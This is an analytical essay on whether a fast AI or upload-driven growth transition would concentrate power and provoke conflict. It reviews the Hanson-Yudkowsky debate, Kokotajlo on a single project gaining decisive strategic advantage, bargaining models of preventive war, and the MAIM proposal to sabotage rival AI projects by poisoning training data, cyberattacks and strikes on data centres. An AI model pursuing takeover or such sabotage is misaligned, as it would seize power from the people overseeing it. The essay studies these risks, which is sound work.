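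Hughes replied that most people doubted they would be better off once their labour was worth almost nothing, whatever happened to their shares. He wanted a guaranteed basic income. Hanson had suggested in a talk at Oxford that the economy might double every couple of weeks, and Hughes wanted governments to slow growth if that began to happen. He called a rapid takeoff "both dangerous and anti-democratic".

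Hanson asked whom Hughes would tax and whom he would pay. Everyone in the scenario is human or upload, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor" would do nicely. But it can be unclear who is poor. A million copies of one upload might each earn $1 a year, a wage Hanson considered possible, while a human lives on $20,000 a year from shares. Each copy is far poorer than the human, but as a family the copies earn fifty times as much. Each copy may also be able to live on $1 a year, while the human would starve on $100. Hughes admitted that this was a serious problem and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

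They also disagreed about whether governments could raise the uploads' wages. Hanson imagined that running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. He can pay them $1 million a year, or make 10,000 copies of himself, hide the computers and pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them. The copies won't report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run uploads efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hughes said employers evade minimum-wage laws today and the answer is to enforce them better, perhaps with cheaper surveillance. But he agreed this would require global governance.

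The example is a stronger argument against a minimum wage than against a basic income. John Smith can hide a payroll, but a government could tax land, which nobody can hide, and pay everyone an equal share. Time might be a greater obstacle, because an economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 64-fold during a parliament's twelve-week summer recess. Most of that growth would go to the people who owned the economy when the recess began.

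### What earlier transitions did for those who went first

In 1994 Hanson thought the first uploads might keep a large advantage. By 2008 he expected only a moderate one, based on his study of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output since two million BC as a combination of three exponential curves, for hunting, farming and industry. Each seems to have grown over a hundred times faster than the one before.

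He updated the figures in June 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. His blog post *History of Transition Inequality*, from the same month, compared what the first adopters had gained from each change.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings | Gains of those who went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | 9 | Later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones |
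| Farming | About 900 years | 7 | Invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 | Western Europeans gained a factor of less than 2.5 in descendants |
| Next (forecast) | A week to a month | – | A moderate advantage |

The forecast assumes that the next transition will speed up growth about as much as the last two did, which Hanson put at 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by these numbers gives about three weeks to three months, so a doubling time of a week would need a larger speedup than either. He expected the transition to come from machines that could do most mental work as well as people. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and he thought improving any smaller part of the economy would matter much less.

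The figure for industry is a rough upper limit. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive in 2008 were descended from those Europeans. A rise from 18% to half is a factor of nearly 2.8, which is slightly more than his figure but much less than the near-total replacement he described among hunters.

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three reasons why the advantage had shrunk. Taking the "outside view" means forecasting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one.

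Hanson's first reason is that each doubling now spans fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, one doubling took hunters about 10,000 generations, farmers 36, and people in the industrial economy less than one. If first movers stay ahead for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, they have had fewer generations in each successive era to outbreed everyone else.

He also argued that people have become better at learning from each other. If groups can't share information, a better method spreads only when its users replace the others. Farming spread partly because neighbours of the first farmers adopted it. Hanson added that economies have become more dependent on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. He expected small groups to find it harder to displace others as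 the world became more interdependent, and concluded that the next transition would bring "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

Hanson said the generation argument was sensitive to changes in generation times, which his uploads would shorten enormously. If making a copy takes a day, a monthly doubling contains 30 generations, nearly as many as a doubling in the farming era. The other two reasons have held up better, but a commenter on the post doubted that they would hold for AI. Farmers and factory owners find it hard to keep their methods secret, whereas a company that keeps its AI on its own server can sell the answers without showing anyone the code. The commenter also pointed out that people who lost their jobs during industrialisation could move to other parts of the economy, while AI might take over most of it. In that case the leaders would depend much less on everyone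 else.

Counting descendants also leaves out much of what people feared. A reader of the earlier post wrote that the inequality that matters is in power, and Hanson acknowledged that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP than in descendants. By 1914 European states ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. By Hanson's measure, a colonised people that kept its numbers did not lose out, even though its members could not choose their government or keep foreign armies out. His comparison is good evidence that latecomers usually survive as a population, but weak evidence that others' early access does them no harm.

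### Measuring a lead in doublings

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If capability doubles every T years and a rival follows the same curve L years behind, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival. With a one-year lead and a fifteen-year doubling time, the ratio is 2^(1/15), or about 1.05.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a one-year lead | Ratio if rivals copy within three months |
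|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.19 |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 8 |

Faster copying helps most when growth is fastest, because cutting the delay from a year to three months removes nine monthly doublings.

The ratio depends only on L divided by T. Suppose growth becomes 180 times faster, so that a doubling takes a month instead of 15 years, and copying also becomes 180 times faster. A one-year lead shrinks to two days, and the leader is still only 1.05 times as capable. Hanson assumes something close to this in his generation argument, where he treats the time before others catch up as a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If that fraction is fixed, a faster transition doesn't increase the ratio.

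Hanson made the general point in *When Is "Soon"?*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had worried that AIs far above human level might have no reason to respect human laws. Hanson argued that people many generations apart have always had enormously different amounts of power, but societies managed the conflict because the generations alive at the same time were roughly equal. If technology, social change and the succession of generations all sped up together, the next 300 years could bring as much change as the last 100,000 and still leave neighbouring generations with comparable power. He compared this to having cancer, and said he might not mind if the disease went ten times faster as long as the other things that mattered went a hundred times faster.

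The comparison also shows that Hanson's answer is weakest for people who don't become uploads. Their lives are the slow process, since a child still takes about two decades to grow up, and adults will go on reading, retraining and voting at much the same speed as before. Hanson may be right that AI companies could keep up with each other, or that one generation of uploads could keep up with the next, but this would do little for someone whose brain still runs at its old speed.

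### Whether improvements stay put

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on their shared blog in late 2008. Hanson and colleagues' book of the debate begins with his 12 November post "Fund UberTool?", which describes companies that make tools for improving other tools. Tools of type A may help improve type B, which helps improve type C, and so on until one of them helps improve type A. Hanson thought such cycles contribute to ordinary economic growth. A lone leader would need to keep a whole cycle to itself.

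Yudkowsky thought an AI could do this by rewriting itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the debate, quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, which he called "foom". He expected the increase to be local because he thought AIs would have great difficulty using each other's improvements. If two AIs of the same design each saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Improvements to source code would face similar barriers, because an AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for one built differently. If projects remained as different from each other as they were in 2008, he wrote, self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread".

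He also believed that algorithms mattered far more than computing power. He estimated that someone with the right program could run a mind about as smart as a human on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. An AI like that could improve a great deal without buying or building anything its rivals might notice.

Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike. He argued that almost every new technology starts in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Car buyers, for example, no longer have to choose between petrol and steam. Once AI developers used similar designs, he expected, they could share and trade their improvements, and growth would spread across the economy. He also expected a superintelligence to need vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, which a few clever ideas could not replace.

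Their disagreement therefore depended on observable facts, including whether AI designs converged, whether one system could use what another had learned, and whether progress came mainly from ideas or from hardware. The review, written about fifteen years later, favours Hanson on all three. Developers have settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. They routinely use parts of one trained network in another. They can even average the numbers that make up two versions of the same image generator and get a meaningful result. The computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this growth was nearly always key to improvements in AI.

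Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before uploads and to see no promise in Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand that Hanson thought might be a good start. The reviewer concludes that Hanson did only a little better overall. Hanson's 1994 scenario depended on uploads coming before AI. His economic argument may still apply to AI, because a company can copy a program as cheaply as an upload, but the copies needn't be people who earn wages and repay loans.

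The evidence on sharing is also limited, because it shows only that developers can use a competitor's improvement once they have it. For much of the period that the review covers, researchers published their methods and companies released trained models, so improvements were often easy to get. A shared design doesn't help a developer whose competitor has stopped publishing. The review therefore undermines Yudkowsky's claim that technical barriers would stop improvements from spreading, but it leaves open whether companies could stop them by secrecy.

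### A slow transition with one winner

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff more precisely, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, much faster than the world economy has ever grown. At that rate a one-year lead gives a ratio of about 1.19, compared with 2 once output doubles every year. People would have at least a few years of obvious warning before a one-year lead became very large.

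Christiano's definition describes total output and doesn't specify how many groups produce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that very few groups could lead a slow transition. He had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He accepted this for the sake of argument and still thought there was a more than 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it used it.

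Kokotajlo started with military history. He compared countries using chess's Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, he thought Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. Navies changed even faster. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that one new ship could defeat something like a whole fleet of old ones.

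No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, because several great powers advanced together and kept each other in check. But if history moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to thirty years. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could plausibly get that far ahead.

Thirty years is two doublings at a fifteen-year doubling time, and fewer in the nineteenth century, when output grew more slowly. So if Kokotajlo's history is right, an output ratio of four or less would have been enough for world conquest. This is possible because output includes wheat and furniture as well as warships. A country with a new kind of weapon can win every battle while being only modestly richer than its enemies. But governing the losers is harder than defeating them. Cortés took the Aztec capital with the help of many thousands of Tlaxcalans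 and other local allies. Kokotajlo, who wrote that he was no historian, counted colonial conquests as victories for technology without discussing such alliances.

He expected many readers to object that no project could take over the world unless it innovated faster than everyone else combined. He answered that a leader can use all published discoveries as well as those it keeps secret. Suppose a leading project makes 12 discoveries a year and nine rivals make 10 each. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, after a year the leader can use 102 discoveries and each rival can use 90, even though the leader made less than an eighth of the total. If discoveries also speed up research, the gap grows faster.

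The result changes if the nine rivals share their discoveries only with each other, because they then have 90 and the leader has only its own 12. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, because he believed AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also said that a successful coalition is just another project, which could gain the decisive advantage itself. That is true, but a coalition of nine projects, possibly in several countries, would be less like the small group that people feared and harder for one person to control.

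The leader must also avoid having its secrets sold, leaked or stolen. Kokotajlo thought investors would support a project for years without demanding a product, citing DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little faster than in 2019, since they would still involve people working in companies and governments. Hanson had supposed that the time others need to catch up might be a fixed fraction of a doubling time. Kokotajlo thought it would stay roughly the same number of months, in which case faster growth would produce a larger lead.

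England's experience during the Industrial Revolution seems to be evidence against relying on secrecy to keep a lead, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. England tried to stop its new technology from leaving, but people smuggled out plans and expertise. Samuel Slater, who had worked his way up in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and helped start machine spinning in Rhode Island the following year, reproducing the spinning frame that Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. Kokotajlo thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from an AI project, which is reasonable, since thousands of mill workers saw Arkwright's machines. At the speeds he was discussing, keeping a secret for twenty years would also have been more than enough to preserve a lead.

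His estimate of one project's lead is too high. In his example, the project starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months, which he said would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If history moved 10 to 100 times faster than it did then, six months would correspond to 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only at 60 times the speed or more.

Converting years in this way also hides the fact that the effect of acceleration on a year's lead depends on who has access to the tools that cause it. Suppose a leader is ahead by the amount of research that used to take a year, and a new AI tool makes research ten times faster. If anyone can buy the tool, the rival can do the missing year's work in about five weeks. The lead in time shrinks to a tenth, and the acceleration does not increase the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's. If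 the leader keeps the tool for itself, the rival still needs a year to do that work, during which the leader does ten years' work.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had found an important flaw in one of the post's key arguments a few months after publishing it. He recommended against including the post in a review of the best posts of 2019, though he offered an improved version. His estimate of more than 30% is therefore best treated as his view in 2019. His point about hoarding doesn't depend on that number or on the conversion of years.

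### How quickly others can copy

According to Claim 1, a faster transition creates a larger lead and leaves fewer people holding it. A given delay puts followers further behind when growth is faster, so the first part holds as long as copying doesn't speed up as much as growth. How many people hold the lead depends mainly on whether others can copy the leader. If the leader publishes everything, anyone with the necessary equipment can join it even in a fast transition, but a leader that keeps its secrets can stay alone for decades in a slow one.

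How long a lead lasts also depends on what rivals have to copy. They can read a published idea the same day. A finished AI model is a file that can be stolen. If capability doubles every month, a thief who obtained the file after a week would be behind by a factor of only about 1.17. But the thief also needs computers to run the model and usually many more to train its successor. Evidence that progress has depended on computing power therefore makes Yudkowsky's basement AI less likely, and suggests that companies and governments that already own large data centres have an advantage.

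Some evidence suggests that AI companies protect their secrets poorly. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that security experts at major AI labs have told him the labs are probably "penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). This is second-hand, but people responsible for security have little reason to exaggerate their own failures. If they are right, an American company's lead over the Chinese state might last only weeks. Its lead over Brazil or Kenya might still last years, because a spy who steals a model has no reason to share it. The gap between the best private models and those anyone can download better indicates how far behind everyone else is.

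Kokotajlo now recommends much more openness between the United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead. Lawfare describes "AI 2040", a policy plan he wrote with many co-authors, in which both countries adopt "tremendous transparency" about AI research so that neither feels it must race the other. If each side could see the other's results within days, even monthly doublings would leave them nearly equal. Other countries would catch up only if the two also shared their results with them, and only if those countries had the computers to use the results.

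## Does a sudden lead cause attack? The atomic monopoly and proposals to sabotage AI projects

A lead can be dangerous even if it lasts only a few years. Tymes thought that when a gap in power opens, the common people act to close it, while Vinge worried about two nearly equal states in the last stage of a race to superintelligence. Both fears fall under claim 2, that a large gap in power makes aggression more likely. Neither man offered much evidence, but political scientists have studied similar gaps between states and between groups within them.

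Aggression could come from a leader that expects to win with few losses, from a rival that is about to fall behind, or from people who revolt after being far behind for generations.

A leader might also ruin everyone else without attacking them. *Post-Darwinian Conflict* (Alaniz, 2005), an essay sent to an Arthur C. Clarke email list, supposes that people would buy mental capacity in proportion to their wealth. The richest person today eats about as much as the poorest, but a mind that fills whole server farms could use many orders of magnitude more energy than a mind on a cheap computer. If energy is limited, the richest minds could use so much that everyone else starves. Alaniz also considered class warfare possible. He gave no figures for how long the starvation would take, which matters because people who saw their energy running out would have a strong reason to fight while they still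 could.

### Why a declining side may attack first

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, one side has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker. Both would do better with any division that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70.

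*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why governments sometimes fail to find a division that both prefer to war. First, they have private information about their strength and an incentive to bluff, so neither knows what the other would accept. Second, a side that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength, which is known as the commitment problem.

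A rising state would like to avoid war while it is still relatively weak, so it promises to be generous later. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more. The declining state knows this and may attack at once, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon stressed that it attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

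A small example illustrates how much power a state must expect to lose before it attacks. A prize yields 1 per period, and each side values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now. Owning the prize forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War reduces the declining side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize forever. If the declining side has a 50% chance of winning today, war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it.

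If there is peace, the declining side can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. After that, the rising side will concede only enough to prevent a war. If the declining side's chance of winning has changed to q by then, war will be worth 10q − 1 to it, so it will get concessions worth that much. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(10q − 1) to it today.

| Chance of winning next period (q) | Most that peace can be worth | Value of war now | Does it attack? |
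|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 2.80 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.43 | About 4 | 4 | It is nearly indifferent |
| 0.46 | 4.24 | 4 | No |

The pace of the decline matters as much as its size. If a side's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.10 in one period, it attacks. If the chance falls by 0.05 a period for eight periods, the side ends up just as weak, but no single step is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. This is the best theoretical support for the belief that a fast transition is more dangerous than a slow one.

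Raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 moves the switch point only from about 0.43 to 0.41, because a higher cost also lets the rising side impose worse terms on the declining side later. But once the cost reaches 4, fighting now is worth at most 1 to the declining side, and the rising side can match that by handing over the whole prize for one period. At that cost or higher, the declining side doesn't attack, however far it expects its power to fall.

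Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a more general condition. Let B be the value of the whole prize over time, M₁ what the rising side can secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining side can secure, and δ the discount factor, here 0.9. Fighting follows if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two rivals together save by staying at peace. If each rival in the example loses 1 by going to war, the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and the declining rival attacks only if q falls below about 0.23.

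This is much lower than 0.43 because Fearon assumes the rising side sets the terms, while Powell asks how much the rising side could credibly concede. If q falls to between 0.23 and 0.43, peace depends on which side can set the terms. An institution that gave the weaker side more say over later bargains might therefore prevent a war without changing the balance of power.

Both versions are heavily simplified. Each state is a single rational actor that cares only about its average payoff. Both sides know the odds of winning a war, how much a war would damage them, and how power will shift, and nobody can enforce a deal. The prize can be divided in any proportion, but a war gives all of it to the winner forever. In the basic model, neither side causes the shift in power or can slow it.

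Fearon relaxed the last assumption and found that a rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their neighbours make compensating gains. An AI company or country could similarly share its models with a rival, though this would help only if the rival could use them.

The assumption about motives also matters. A leader who wanted the others to have an equal share would keep its promises even without a court to enforce them, but this would prevent a war only if the others could recognise its goodwill in time.

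History gives the theory some support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of the Balkans once its army had grown. Fearon finds it hard to argue that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

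Fearon also described a more immediate danger, which can arise even when neither side's power is declining. He gave the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first improves the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that leaders often face this extreme case, since countries live at peace for years with the same weapons that supposedly make attack irresistible.

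### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, and the Soviet government knew that the American stockpile would grow. Either government might have had a reason to strike early, but neither attacked the other.

The United States attacked at the start of its atomic monopoly, bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki within four weeks of its first test. The bombings are good evidence that a country at war may use a new weapon almost as soon as it works. Since the United States was already at war with Japan, they don't support the claim that a new lead starts wars.

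After the war, the American lead was smaller than it looked. The United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. Each was stored in pieces and took 39 men more than two days to assemble. In 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect the attack to force a surrender, and thought Soviet troops could still advance rapidly into Western Europe.

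Some people nevertheless wanted to use the lead while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union soon.

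Several of the best-known calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet atomic test. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. Truman's advisers considered preventive war in their strategy review that spring and rejected it.

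The American government had also tried to negotiate. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, inspectors would look for secret work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it.

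The disagreement about order looks like a commitment problem. The American plan required Moscow to stop work on its own bomb and trust Washington to disarm later, while the Soviet plan required Washington to give up its lead and trust Moscow to admit inspectors later. Whichever side moved first would lose its means of making the other keep its word. The two governments may also not have wanted an agreement very much, in which case a better order would not have produced one.

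The United States may have held back from a strike for several reasons. The most practical is that it couldn't be confident of winning without unacceptable losses, because it had so few bombs and the Soviet army could overrun its allies. This corresponds to the point in the model at which war becomes too destructive to be worthwhile, whatever the future holds. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and more probably by mid-1953. A state that misjudges when its lead will end may miss its chance to attack.

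Many Americans also thought a surprise attack would be wrong, and they remembered Pearl Harbor. Truman's government could instead arm its allies, build more bombs and deter a Soviet attack. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat, but the American government evidently found waiting acceptable.

All these explanations lead to the same outcome, so we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. The difference matters for AI because software is easy to copy, whereas plutonium was slow to produce, which kept the American lead small for years. If the United States had been able to copy a bomb as easily as a computer program, it might have had thousands by 1946, and only the moral objection would have been left to prevent an attack.

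The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than the model implies. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He responded to the American lead with espionage, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. A rival that expects to catch up by theft has much less reason to attack, so a leader with poor security may be safer from preventive war than one that guards its secrets well.

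### Sabotage between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect governments to be less patient with AI. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The first country to do this might gain a "strategic monopoly", their term for complete dominance over its rivals.

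Proposals to sabotage AI projects add a reason to attack that is missing from the atomic case. A state racing towards superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every other country. Its rivals therefore have cause to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. Even excellent intentions on the leading state's part would not reassure them, because a well-meaning state could still have an accident.

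Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. A government worried about a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It might then corrupt the training data or cause chips to fail more often, launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. If every government expects such attacks, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so they may all hold back. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection. Construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

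The commitment model helps to explain why sabotage could work where threats of war would not be believed. War between nuclear powers would probably be so destructive that neither would start one merely to avoid decline. A state that secretly attacks a rival's training run risks far less, and the attack may postpone the shift in power even though it doesn't secure dominance for the attacker. Low-risk sabotage could therefore make small attacks more likely and a successful bid for dominance less likely.

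The historical precedents for MAIM are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposals and the American government's discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. No attack followed in either case, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Their other example, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iran's enrichment equipment, but Iran later built more, so the attack delayed the project without deterring it.

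The Second World War provides a clearer case of sabotage. Norwegian commandos blew up part of the Vemork heavy-water plant in 1943 to hinder Germany's atomic research. American bombers attacked the plant later that year, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the plant's remaining heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians. Germany was much further from a bomb than the Allies had feared. Overestimating an AI project in the same way in peacetime could start a conflict over superintelligence even if nobody was close to building it.

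Israel also destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons or an ally prepared to fight over the loss. The attacks fit the idea that states strike when they risk little, but we can infer little from them about how the United States or China would respond.

Deterrence also requires the parties to know what is happening. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training an AI are hard to predict even without bugs, so saboteurs can hide what they do. But a company that blames its own engineers for a failed training run has no new reason to fear a foreign government. The saboteur can't be sure the attack worked, either. Hidden sabotage may slow a project, but it can deter rivals only if they know about the threat and think it effective.

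RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an analysis of geopolitical risks in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests that uncertainty about what the technology will do might make pressure for preventive action especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear.

In the earlier example, suppose the declining state thinks there is some chance that q will fall to 0.10, and that it will otherwise stay at 0.50. If the state must decide now, it attacks once the chance of the fall exceeds about one in six, so a government might attack without being convinced that superintelligence is coming. But if it can wait for better evidence and still attack in time, waiting is usually better. The danger of attack is greatest when a government believes the evidence will arrive too late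 to act on.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, discuss whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out variables that affect the risk of preventive war. They consider both states that want AGI's advantages for themselves and states that want to deny them to rivals. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

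Some critics accept much of this diagnosis but reject threats of sabotage as the remedy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. RAND describes a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would develop defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons and make the AI industry harder to disrupt, without trying to win the race or slow it.

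Resilience addresses the cause of preventive war in the model. If a state can protect its power grid, weapons and computer networks from a more advanced rival, its chances will not fall as far. If better defences kept q at 0.46 instead of 0.10, the state would no longer have a reason to attack. The proposal depends on a state being able to defend itself against a much more intelligent opponent. This is more plausible when the lead is a few months in a slow transition than when the lead might produce thousands of years' worth of research.

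Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of these worries. They want governments to agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a centre that only answers customers' questions. AI systems might carry out the inspections without revealing trade secrets. They also deny that they are urging states to attack, and present MAIM mainly as a description of what rivals will do anyway. This denial is fair about bombing, but they do recommend developing more ways to launch cyberattacks on AI projects. A rival could reasonably treat that preparation as a threat.

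Inspections might also make a negotiated limit easier to reach. Powell discusses a result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that provides military strength. They never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. But bargaining can break down if a single concession changes it sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might, because the side that gains the pass will use it to demand more. Similarly, governments might be able to agree on gradual limits to the number of AI chips each may use. Permission to run a system that could rapidly improve itself would be much more like giving up the pass, because it could change the balance suddenly.

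Governments might also respond to a rival's lead by taking greater risks with their own projects. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control greater than one in ten to avoid falling behind. This could end in disaster without any attack, and a rival may find such risk-taking harder to deter than an invasion because each government can regard its own gamble as self-defence.

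### Inequality and revolt

A government can order an attack on another country, but a revolt requires large numbers of people to take part. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether inequality leads people to revolt. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) recount in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* that by the end of the 1980s, studies had found that inequality increased conflict, reduced it, did both at different levels, or had no effect.

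Later studies seemed to rule out inequality as a cause of civil war. Fearon and David Laitin in 2003, and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler in 2004, found no reliable link between civil war and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Collier and Hoeffler argued that people feel aggrieved in every society, so grievance can't explain why only some societies have civil wars. On this view, civil war depends on whether money, terrain and a weak government make rebellion feasible.

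But a country where every ethnic group has rich and poor members can have the same Gini coefficient as one where a single group owns nearly everything. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, argue that such measures miss important aspects of political exclusion and economic inequality. People usually rebel as members of an organised group, so the gap between groups may matter more than the gap between individuals.

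Cederman and colleagues tested this worldwide. They laid maps of ethnic groups' settlement areas over a map of economic output in 1990 to estimate how each group's output per person compared with its country's average. They followed about 450 groups a year from 1991 to 2005 and counted 52 outbreaks of conflict. Their main analysis left out groups of fewer than 500,000 people because the estimates for them were unreliable. This left 3,967 yearly observations and 42 outbreaks, or about one outbreak for every 94 years that a group was observed.

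Poor and rich groups both fought more often than groups near the average. After allowing for national income, population and other factors, the estimates imply that a group with half or twice the average output had about 2.3 times the odds of entering a conflict in a given year. For a group with a third or three times the average, the odds were about eight times as high. Exclusion from national government multiplied the odds by a further 3.2.

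These results seriously challenge the view that grievances don't matter, but they don't quite match Tymes's account, in which the commoners turn on the elite. Some of the groups in the data were rich and wanted to leave. Slovenes and Croats, for example, were wealthier than most of Yugoslavia and could feel that they were subsidising everyone else. People who have moved far ahead of their neighbours might likewise fight to stop sharing.

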